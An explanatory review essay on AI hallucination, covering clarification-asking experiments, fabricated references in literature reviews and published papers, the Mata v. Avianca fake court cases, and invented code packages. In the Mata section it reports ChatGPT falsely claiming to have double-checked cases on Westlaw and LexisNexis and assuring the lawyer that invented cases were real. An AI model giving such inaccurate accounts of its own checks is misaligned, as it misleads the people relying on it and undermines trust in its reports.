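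This is useful evidence that missing information and fabrication are separate problems, but it covers only cited claims, so fabrication in the rest of a report could have increased undetected. Readers may also find a well-sourced answer to the wrong question harder to spot than an invented answer, because all its links work.

The agents rarely noticed that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports in which the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, so this result doesn't show that stating an assumption is harmful.

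### Asking instead of guessing

The user often has the missing information, so the obvious remedy is for the model to ask for it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward without specifying the year, and the accompanying table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A standard model combined the two years into one incorrect answer. Asking which year the user meant would have prevented the error.

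Current models seldom ask a question when a request leaves out information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, collected real requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them in stages. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". On requests as vague as this, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%.

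Those rates are far below the 33.7% that Sadi and colleagues found. The difference may come from the type of request. "Of which tribe was this chief?" has no sensible general answer, whereas a model can do something passable with an article without knowing what the user wants. Agents that carry out office tasks also vary in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions with underspecified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, when it may already have done much work on a wrong assumption.

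Telling a model to ask more does work, but crudely. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-27B, and also trained the same model to ask:

| Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the request is very vague | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With the prompt, the model asked almost as often about complete requests as about vague ones, so it had become more inquisitive without getting much better at noticing gaps. Training taught it to tell the two apart. The method works as follows:

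1. The researchers give a stronger model a vague request together with the details they removed, and it proposes several questions that an assistant could ask.
2. A simulated user replies to each question, revealing a hidden detail only if the question asks for it. Each set of revealed details then becomes the starting point for further questions, which builds up a map of possible conversations.
3. Each question that uncovers something new earns a reward with two parts. One part counts the details it uncovers immediately, up to a cap. The other is the average quality of the final answers that the conversation could still lead to, minus a small penalty for every further turn.
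4. Training makes the model more likely to ask the questions that earned more than the alternatives at the same point in a conversation.

The reward for later answers discourages questions that uncover a detail but don't help, and the penalty discourages asking the user too many questions. On very vague requests, the score for how well the model's final answers matched the user's full requirements rose from 0.38 to 0.67 out of 1 after training. This score penalises both omissions and unsupported assumptions.

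The improvement will probably be smaller with real users. Zhang and colleagues describe their gains as a likely upper bound because the simulated user always cooperates and has a precise goal. The skill also transferred only partly to AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. The trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%, and a Gemma model trained the same way did so on 34.4%.

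Other training experiments had similar results. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly chooses between asking and answering 84% of the time. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether a model can work out what a speaker is referring to. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the dialogues that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Stopping after the right number of questions was also difficult. After training on examples, a model asked the right number in 89.1% of dialogues that needed two questions, but in only 66.7% of those that needed three.

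Clarification can only recover what the user left out, and these experiments measure whether models do that. A user can say which chief or year they mean, but usually can't supply the fact they are asking for. In the data from Sadi and colleagues, the models sensibly queried questions whose subject was missing, but once they had the subject, they answered those same questions wrongly about 46% of the time.

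## Requests for scholarly references

People who ask a chatbot for references usually want papers they don't yet know about, so they can't supply the missing details. They can only add conditions, such as a narrower topic, a range of years, a number of references or an instruction to include only real ones. Researchers have tested all of these conditions. Some made no clear difference, and asking for recent papers or long lists mostly made the references worse.

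In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. According to *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references in these reviews and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Aljamaan (2024) asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts and scored the results on six bibliographic details and relevance, with higher scores meaning more hallucination. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and Elicit and SciSpace, two tools designed for finding research papers, scored 1. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave no references.

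### Narrower topics

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports an experiment on how narrowing the topic affects GPT-4o's citations. In June 2025, psychologists at Deakin University asked the model for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each in a fresh session. The prompts told it to act as an academic researcher and cite at least 20 peer-reviewed sources, preferably from the past ten years. The reviews covered major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with slight or imagined flaws in their appearance. For each disorder, one prompt asked for a general overview and another asked for a review of digital treatments, which narrowed the topic without giving the model any extra information.

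GPT-4o produced 176 references. If the researchers couldn't find one in any database, they looked through the journal issue where it had supposedly appeared. They concluded that the model had fabricated 35 references, or 19.9%.

| Review | References | Fabricated | Real and fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 35 | 1 (3%) | 26 (74%) |
| Depression, digital treatments | 33 | 3 (9%) | 15 (45%) |
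| Binge eating, general | 36 | 6 (17%) | 18 (50%) |
| Binge eating, digital treatments | 24 | 11 (46%) | 8 (33%) |
| Body dysmorphic, general | 31 | 10 (32%) | 3 (10%) |
| Body dysmorphic, digital treatments | 17 | 4 (24%) | 7 (41%) |

Overall, the fabrication rate was 16.7% in the general reviews and 24.3% in the specialised ones. This difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five if the type of review made no difference). For binge eating disorder alone, the gap was much larger and significant (P = 0.01). For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had the lower fabrication rate, and far more of its references were fully accurate.

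The lower fabrication rate for body dysmorphic disorder is based on very few references. GPT-4o gave only 17 in that review, although it was told to give at least 20. If it had reached 20 by inventing three more, the fabrication rate would have been 35%, slightly above the rate for the general review.

The condition made a clearer difference. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on depression, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. This fits the idea that models fabricate more about subjects that appear rarely in their training text, but it doesn't explain why the general review of body dysmorphic disorder went so badly.

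The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers ran each prompt only once. Their significance tests treat the 24 references in a review as separate observations, but all 24 come from a single text in which each reference can influence the next. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran each prompt three times on ten models. Of the references that a model gave in at least two runs, 88.9% matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Invented references tend to change from run to run, so a second run of the experiment could have given quite different numbers.

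An even smaller comparison suggests the opposite. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* also describes how McGowan and colleagues asked Bard for references on a broad psychiatric topic and on a specific one. None of the 10 references on the broad topic were accurate, while all 5 on the specific topic had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors. With only 15 references on two different subjects, this is little more than an anecdote, but it is a reason not to treat "narrower is worse" as a rule.

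Many of GPT-4o's invented references had working links. The model supplied DOIs for 33 of them, and 21 of these led to real articles on unrelated subjects, while the other 12 led nowhere. A reader who checks only whether the DOI works would therefore accept nearly two thirds of these references. Wrong DOIs were also the most common error in the real references, 64 of which contained at least one mistake. (The discussion section of the paper gives 77 as the number with errors, but according to the results 77 is the number without any.)

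### Demands for indexed or verifiable references

A user can also keep the topic fixed and put stricter conditions on the references. Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026), in *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, tried this with ten questions about endodontics, the branch of dentistry concerned with root canals. They put each question to ChatGPT, running GPT-5, and to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three different prompts:

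- The simple prompt requested references without further conditions.
- The second prompt required references indexed in PubMed, a large database of medical research.
- The strictest prompt told the model to act as an expert academic librarian and give only real, verifiable references with correct DOIs.

The models gave five references each time, 300 in total. Two investigators scored each reference 0 if it was fabricated, 1 if it was real but contained an error, and 2 if it was fully accurate.

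| Prompt | ChatGPT, mean score | Claude, mean score | ChatGPT, correct DOIs | Claude, correct DOIs | Title errors, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.22 | 1.70 | 36% | 86% | 24% |
| PubMed only | 1.24 | 1.78 | 30% | 90% | 37% |
| Librarian, real references only | 1.28 | 1.88 | 40% | 96% | 17% |

Mean scores rose slightly with each stricter prompt, but the effect was not significant (P = 0.249). Averaged over both models, the strictest prompt scored 0.12 points higher than the simplest, while the gap between the models was 0.54 points. The experiment was small, and Adıgüzel and Çeler acknowledge that it may have missed modest effects, so the strictest prompt may help a little.

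Title errors differed significantly between prompts, but they didn't fall steadily as the prompts became stricter. They were most common with the PubMed prompt, which also had the most journal errors (24%) but the fewest author errors (6%). Chance could easily produce the difference between the simple prompt's 24% and the strictest prompt's 17%. I would be reluctant to base advice on this pattern.

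Each model wholly invented only one reference in 150, a far lower rate than GPT-4o's one in five. But 62.7% of ChatGPT's references had DOI errors and 46.7% had title errors, compared with 9.3% and 5.3% of Claude's. Adıgüzel and Çeler counted a reference as real if they could trace it to an existing article despite such errors, and they note that other classifications might give higher fabrication rates. The GPT-4o experiment required a close match on both title and authors, so its researchers might have counted some of ChatGPT's references as fabricated.

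ChatGPT's errors also tended to occur in the same references, as we would expect from the field-by-field calculation. If errors in the title, journal, DOI, authors and year had been independent, about 12% of its references would have been entirely correct, but 25.3% were.

Adıgüzel and Çeler used the public web versions of both chatbots in April 2026 without changing any settings. They don't report whether web search was on, so it is unclear whether the models were working from memory. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's web tools are on by default, so search may have contributed to the low rate of wholly invented references. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude could also partly reflect how often each searched.

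### Recent papers

Users often want the latest research, which is the hardest kind for a model without search to supply. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) measured the effect of such demands on models with no access to documents. They gave four models 144 questions of the form "What evidence supports..." and asked for a paragraph with exactly five references. In a second version, the references also had to come from a set range of years. The ranges all ended in 2025 and had a median length of five years. In a third version, they asked for a survey of related work with eight references. The final version combined the range of years and the survey with an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents.

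The researchers looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. The table shows the share that they could match to a real work:

| Model | Five references | Five from set years | Survey with eight references | All constraints combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
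| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Every model gave much worse references when the prompt required recent publication years. At most 2.6% of the references had dates outside the requested range, but the researchers couldn't find most of the papers. A user who checked only the dates would notice nothing wrong.

Zhao, Tang and Qian classed the remaining references as fabricated if the databases contained nothing similar, and as unresolved if there was a partial match. By this standard, Claude's fabrication rate rose from 15.7% to 34.7% when the prompt specified the years, and GPT-4o's rose from 28.1% to 45.1%. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, but couldn't settle the other 15. The true fabrication rates are therefore probably higher.

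Because every range ended in 2025, the experiment can't separate the effect of stating a range from the effect of asking for recent work. A model's training data contains nothing about papers published after its cutoff, and fewer discussions of papers published shortly before it. A request for papers from the 1990s might do no harm.

Naser compared recent with established work more directly. One prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and the other asked for key papers from the most significant advances of 2020–2025. Naser could not confirm 55.0% of the references from the first prompt and 74.1% of those from the second. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. A standing instruction required the models to cite only papers they were "confident exist", but also to list at least eight.

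The direction of this result is more reliable than the size of the rates. Naser counted a reference as hallucinated if its match with a database record scored below 80 out of 100, so the count included many real papers with garbled details. Across the whole study, which also included a task where models chose from a supplied list of papers, 41.7% of references counted as hallucinated, compared with 17.4% if the cut-off is 65. An automated web check of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 found that 71 were genuine.

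Naser also concludes that requests for citations cause fabricated citations, because the models gave no references in 3,030 replies to prompts that didn't request any. But those prompts told the models not to cite specific papers. The result shows that models obey such an instruction, but not how often they would add references when given no instruction about them.

In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of models' references that were invented rose with the publication year the models gave, from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. This is a correlation, since the models chose the dates, but it is consistent with both experiments.

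Subject area mattered too. In Naser's data, 26.6% of references on language processing and AI counted as hallucinated, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering. AI researchers publish much of their work openly online, while structural engineers mostly publish in subscription journals, so the models have probably seen less structural engineering research. None of these experiments asked for papers by a named author or from a named journal. The PubMed prompt comes closest, so the effect of those requests can only be inferred.

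### Longer lists

Asking for more references mostly lowers their quality. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open-weight models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics. The models couldn't search, and the researchers checked the title, authors, venue, year and DOI separately. The share of correct titles fell in all nine models as the list grew. Multiplying that share by the number of references requested shows what a user would get from an average list:

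| Model | Correct titles in a list of 5 | Correct titles in a list of 10 | Correct titles in a list of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Asking the second model for 15 references instead of 5 adds 10 entries, of which only about 2.4 have a correct title. With the third model, a user would have to check 10 extra references to gain, on average, half a correct one. A longer list contains more real papers, so it may suit someone who plans to check every entry, but it is clearly worse for anyone who doesn't.

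Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply. They suggest that models list the best-memorized references first. If so, asking for a fixed number is risky because the model has to continue after those run out. Asking for "up to five" references might avoid this, but none of these experiments tested that wording.

Some models stop early and give fewer references. In Naser's experiment, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references, while most of the other models gave between 6,800 and 9,000 in response to the same prompts. It also had the lowest hallucination rate, at 11.4%. GPT-5-nano gave the fewest references and had the second-lowest rate. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained these models to cite only when they are confident. They may also know the literature better, and an experiment that compares different models can't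 separate the two explanations.

Zhao, Tang and Qian's survey prompt, which requested eight references instead of five, is a partial exception to the pattern. With this prompt, the share of Claude's references that matched a real work rose from 38.1% to 47.5%. But the prompt also changed the task. A survey lets the model cite the best-known work in the field, whereas a paragraph supporting one claim needs papers about that claim. GPT-4o showed no significant change, and Qwen did much worse. Even for Claude, the number of unmatched references per answer rose from 3.1 to 4.2, because the list was longer.

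Citation style made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues tried eight styles, including APA, Chicago and Vancouver, and the error rate for any field varied by less than 4 percentage points between them. However, the models had to return the same five fields whichever style the prompt named, so the experiment doesn't test whether asking for fewer details, for example by leaving out the DOI, would reduce errors.

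These models got authors wrong more often than any other field. When asked for 15 references, no model gave correct authors for more than 13.3% of them. Adıgüzel and Çeler found author errors in only about 12% of references, but nearly all the references they checked were real, and they accepted author lists shortened with "et al." Chen and colleagues counted every reference, including invented ones, and tested smaller models without search.

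### Invented references in published work

Experiments measure what models produce, but authors can check a list before they publish it. To find out how many invented references get through, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints and working papers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Their method avoids having to decide whether each individual reference is an invention:

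1. Software searches two large scholarly databases for the title of each reference.
2. A language model removes references to things other than academic works, such as news articles, and corrects titles that the software had extracted badly. The software then searches again.
3. The researchers look up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Those they still can't verify count as unmatched.
4. Some references were already unmatched before chatbots became common, because of typing errors and gaps in the databases. The researchers treat that earlier rate as a baseline, and count only the excess above it as hallucinated.

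The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimate that 2025 papers in these four collections contain 146,932 hallucinated references.

These rates are far below the 19.9% to 91.4% that Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite from experiments between 2023 and 2025. The figures don't conflict, because people still find many of their references without a chatbot and presumably remove some of the invented ones. The estimate also leaves out real papers with wrong details and real papers that don't support the claim. It assumes that nothing else pushed up the unmatched rate after 2022. The rate was higher in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of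 AI use, which is some evidence for that assumption.

The number of papers with a few unmatched references grew much faster than the number where at least half were unmatched. This is what we would expect if authors accept a chatbot's mixture of real and invented references without checking each one. We can't tell from the published papers what the authors asked for, so these figures don't show which prompts were responsible.

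Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after editing and peer review. Checking may become harder because Google Scholar contains a growing number of entries for works that don't exist, taken from other papers' reference lists. A title that appears there only as a citation is therefore weak evidence that the paper exists.

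Similar problems have appeared in corporate publications. In October 2025, the accounting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, later examined the report's 45 citations. According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*, only 5 accurately pointed to real sources. Another 12 were too vague to check, and 28 reworded the titles of real sources or added false details to them, much like the references ChatGPT gave in the endodontics experiment. The *Financial Times* also verified problems in the report.

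About half of the report's claims were also false or misattributed, by GPTZero's count. For example, the report described an Emirates chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights, but Sara was a robot assistant that couldn't alter bookings. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* says that UBS, Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and Britain's National Health Service disputed what the report said about them. GPTZero suggests that an AI research tool produced false claims to satisfy a request for real-world examples of AI agents. If so, the request demanded details that the tool couldn't supply, but this is only a guess. KPMG withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published, but didn't explain how its staff had used AI.

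## Requests for court cases

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions much as researchers cite papers. A citation gives the names of the parties, the court, the year, and the volume and page where the decision appears in a published series called a reporter. A chatbot can generate all of these details for a case that never existed. *Mata v. Avianca* is an unusually well-documented example because the lawyer responsible gave the court his ChatGPT history and the judge quoted the prompts.

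Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight in August 2019. An international treaty, the Montreal Convention, gives passengers two years to sue, so Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or tolled, the two-year limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

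### The prompts that produced the cases

In a declaration quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, Schwartz later said that he began with "a broader question about tolling". According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the actual prompt was less open and told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the treaty. ChatGPT described the treaty and the relevant bankruptcy law in general terms, said that the answer depended on the country where the passenger sued, and then concluded that bankruptcy did pause the time limit. The reply cited no cases and didn't invent anything, but it misdescribed the law. Castel notes that courts have generally read the treaty as aiming for a uniform time limit across countries.

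ChatGPT began fabricating answers when Schwartz asked it for cases. He told it to "provide case law in support" of the argument, and to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. (A holding is the point of law that a court decides.) He also wrote "show me more cases" and "give me some cases". Six of the cases that ChatGPT supplied and Schwartz used do not exist. ChatGPT also gave him at least two real ones, which he found in his firm's research service, so finding some of the cases was no reason to trust the rest.

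These requests specified the treaty, the legal issue and the outcome Schwartz wanted, and one specified the type of court. They also presupposed that courts had ruled that way, though at least one had ruled the opposite way. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), a passenger sued the owner of American Airlines almost three years after the flight and made the same argument about bankruptcy. The court rejected it and dismissed the claim, according to a summary on the research site Midpage, *Ireland v. AMR Corp*.

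At the sanctions hearing, Castel asked Schwartz whether he had asked ChatGPT what the law was, "or only for a case to support you", according to live notes published by Inner City Press (2023). A question about the law, such as "Have courts allowed a bankruptcy to extend this deadline?", is just as specific about the subject as a request for a supporting case, but *Ireland* would be a good answer only to the question. Nobody knows whether the ChatGPT of early 2023 would have found that answer, and it might have invented cases on both sides.

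### The text of decisions that no court wrote

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT for the decisions themselves. Each time it produced text labelled a "brief excerpt", with the names of the parties, legal analysis and citations to further cases. He cited the cases in a filing on 1 March 2023. Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of them, and the court ordered copies. Schwartz then got partial texts of the six invented cases from ChatGPT and gave them to the court.

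The excerpts looked authentic partly because their identifying numbers were real. Castel looked up three of the cases by reporter citation and by docket number, which is the number a court gives to a case file:

| Invented case | Real case at that reporter citation | Real case with that docket number |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | J.D. v. Azar | Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General |
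| Miller v. United Airlines | Greenleaf v. Garlock | Vitale v. First Fidelity |
| Petersen v. Iran Air | United States v. ISS Marine Services | Cummins-Allison v. Kappos |

Most of the DOIs that GPT-4o gave its invented papers likewise led to real but unrelated articles.

The text of *Varghese* was much less convincing than its citation. It begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese, becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. Castel examined 12 of the decisions that *Varghese* cites. Four do not exist, and two share a name with a real decision but have a false citation. The other six are real and correctly cited, but they don't contain the words quoted from them or don't support the point they are cited for.

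The two partly real citations suggest that the model had learned part of each one and filled in the rest with probable text. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is in volume 516 of the Supreme Court's reports, but ChatGPT placed it in volume 516 of a different series, at a page where another case appears. For *In re BDC 56*, it also kept the real volume number, 330, but changed the series and page.

ChatGPT didn't always answer such requests with a fabrication. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison describes trying to reproduce the *Varghese* excerpt that May. Given the same request for a complete summary of the case, ChatGPT sometimes wrote a realistic one and sometimes replied that it couldn't find any information. OpenAI may also have changed the model between Schwartz's use of it and Willison's test.

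### Asking whether the case was real

Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT about its own citations. The AI Incident Database's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023) reproduces the three questions and answers. He first asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT said it was and repeated the full citation. He then asked for its source. ChatGPT apologised for earlier confusion and claimed that "upon double-checking" it had found the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of US law. When he finally asked whether the other cases were fake, it said they were real and could be found in the same databases.

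All three answers were wrong. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of whether they persuaded him to file the cases, though people often tell the story as if they did. In his *Affidavit* (2023) that May, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which implies that he relied on its assurance. In June, he said he had asked these questions only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake. Castel treated the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

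ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and, as Willison points out, had no way to. Willison suggests that it claimed to have done so because people commonly reply that way when asked if they are sure. The question also gave it no new information about the case. If Schwartz asked in the same chat, ChatGPT was still working from the earlier conversation, which treated *Varghese* as real throughout, and a "yes" is a likely continuation of such a conversation.

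A "yes" is useful only if the model says it much less often about invented cases than about real ones. In a hypothetical list of 100 real and 100 invented cases, the model confirms 95 of the real ones and 80 of the invented ones. Of the 175 cases it confirms, 95 (54%) are real. The user already knew that half the cases on the list were real, so they learn almost nothing from a "yes".

The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues used two independent answers, but a model that can read its first answer can repeat it. Even when two independent answers agree, that doesn't prove a case exists, though disagreement is a good reason for suspicion.

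Checks outside the chatbot immediately revealed problems with the *Varghese* decision. Schwartz admitted that he had looked for the full decision and couldn't find it, but he told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to access. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find it by name or citation, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that it was not authentic. Castel fined Schwartz, his firm, and the colleague who had signed the filings a total of $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool for legal research is not inherently improper, and that the record would have looked quite different if Schwartz and his colleague had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

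### Questions about real cases

*Mata* shows how such requests can go wrong, but not how often. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic figures. The researchers chose random cases from US federal district courts, appeals courts and the Supreme Court, and asked four models about them: ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Developers have long since replaced all four, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

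The simplest questions asked whether a case existed. Harder ones asked for its holding or its relationship to another case as precedent. That relationship depends on what both courts decided. On questions the researchers could check against a known answer, ChatGPT 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 58%, and Llama 2 the highest, at 88%. The researchers mostly ran the models at temperature zero, so random word choice doesn't explain these errors.

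Like many published hallucination rates, the 58% includes wrong statements about real cases. The study's questions named a real case and asked the model for facts about it, whereas Schwartz described the ruling he wanted and asked for a case. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a request like his produces an invented case.

The models did better on prominent cases and courts, which fits the pattern for scholarly references. A random sample of federal cases includes many that lawyers rarely cite, so the error rate for famous decisions was probably lower than the overall rate. The models also did better on newer cases, whereas requests for recent papers produced worse references. These findings may be compatible, since a "newer" case in such a sample can still be old enough for later decisions and textbooks to have discussed it at length.

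Dahl and colleagues also tested questions that took a legal error for granted. The models often accepted the error and gave answers that sounded legitimate. The researchers mention a known example in which ChatGPT produced a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, although she had joined the majority.

When a prompt contains a false premise, an answer can't be faithful to both the prompt and the facts. Dahl and colleagues suggest that accuracy about the world may matter most for people without a lawyer, while experienced lawyers may be less vulnerable to this kind of error. But *Mata* is a reason not to rely too much on experience. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but almost entirely in state courts, and he was researching a treaty and a bankruptcy rule that he didn't know.

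The study also found that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and that it improved only after the researchers recalibrated it. This is broader evidence than the three questions in *Mata* that a model's confidence is a bad test of a legal citation.

### Research tools that search legal databases

Legal publishers sell tools that retrieve documents from their databases before a model answers. Some advertised this as a solution to hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested such claims in a preregistered study of Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 but still too often for a lawyer to skip checking its answers.

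The difference between these rates and the 58% in the earlier study doesn't measure the effect of retrieval, because the two studies used different questions. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence that the tools helped, although they may differ from GPT-4 in ways other than retrieval.

A guarantee that citations are real also doesn't ensure that the model uses them correctly. Retrieval can supply real decisions, but the model still has to choose the relevant one and state correctly what the court held. The six real decisions in the *Varghese* excerpt show that errors can remain even when the name and citation are right. To find them, a lawyer would have to read each decision, not just confirm that it exists.

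### Counting court decisions

Courts have dealt with many similar filings since *Mata*. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI tools fabricated. It shows what kinds of fabrications reach courts and how judges respond, but it can't be used to work out how often a prompt leads to one. A case enters the database only if someone files the material, someone else notices the fabrication, and a court writes about it.

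A growing count could mean that more people are using chatbots for legal work, that courts are getting better at spotting invented cases, or that judges are mentioning them more often. The count could grow even while models fabricate less. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many times people asked for cases and how many of the answers contained invented ones, and court decisions record neither number.

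## Packages and functions invented for ordinary coding tasks

A programmer who asks a chatbot for code usually wants a working program and doesn't care which packages it uses. The request can be clear, name nothing false and have a good answer, but the model still has to supply the names of packages and functions, and it may invent them. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives an example in which the user wanted a tool that draws a diagram of an existing database. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a package called @dbml/sql-to-dbml, which doesn't exist. (Names that start with @dbml belong to an existing project, so nobody else can register this one.)

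### From a request to an import line

Most programs use packages of code that other people have published. A Python program loads a package with a line like `import numpy`, which works only if the package is already on the computer. If it isn't, the programmer runs a command like `pip install numpy`, which downloads it from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The registry for JavaScript is npm. Anyone can publish a package on either.

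Import lines usually come at the top of a program, so the model has to name packages before it writes the code that uses them. A name almost always follows the word "import", which probably pushes the model to produce one, much as a half-written reference does.

A model can invent four different things in such code:

| Invention | When the error appears | Who could make it real |
|---|---|---|
| A package | On installation, or at the import line | Anyone who registers the name |
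| A function in a real package | Usually when the program reaches the call | The package's maintainers |
| A parameter (an option passed to a function) | When the program reaches the call, if at all | The package's maintainers |
| A version of a real package | On installation | The package's maintainers |

This short program contains an invented function:

```python
import numpy as np

minutes = [412, 455, 463, 471, 980]
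print("Pupils:", len(minutes))
print("Typical sleep:", np.trimmed_mean(minutes, 0.2))
```

NumPy is a real and very popular package, but it has no function called trimmed_mean. Python loads NumPy, prints the number of pupils, and stops with an error at the last line. If that line were in code that runs once a month, the programmer might not see the error for weeks. The name is plausible because SciPy, a related package, has a function called trim_mean that calculates a trimmed mean.

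An invented parameter can be harder to notice. Some functions accept any named option and ignore those they don't recognize, so the program runs but the invented option has no effect.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested six models on three sets of programming tasks that require packages. Between 8.1% and 40% of the responses used library features that don't exist, depending on the model and the tasks. Each model was either small or is now old. The count is based on types of error message, so it probably includes some ordinary bugs.

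### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) is the largest study of invented packages. In the study, 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the requests were popular questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half by turning descriptions of popular packages into one-sentence requests.

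The models generated 2.23 million package names, and 19.7% of them were not in the registries. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Very few of these names came from the code. Import lines name modules, the units of code inside a package, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. For example, programmers install Beautiful Soup as beautifulsoup4 but import it as bs4. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected names from any install commands in the output and from the model's answers to two further questions. They showed the model the code and asked which packages the code needed, and they showed it the original request and asked which packages would help. The second answer had to begin with a package name, so the model couldn't say that the task needed none.

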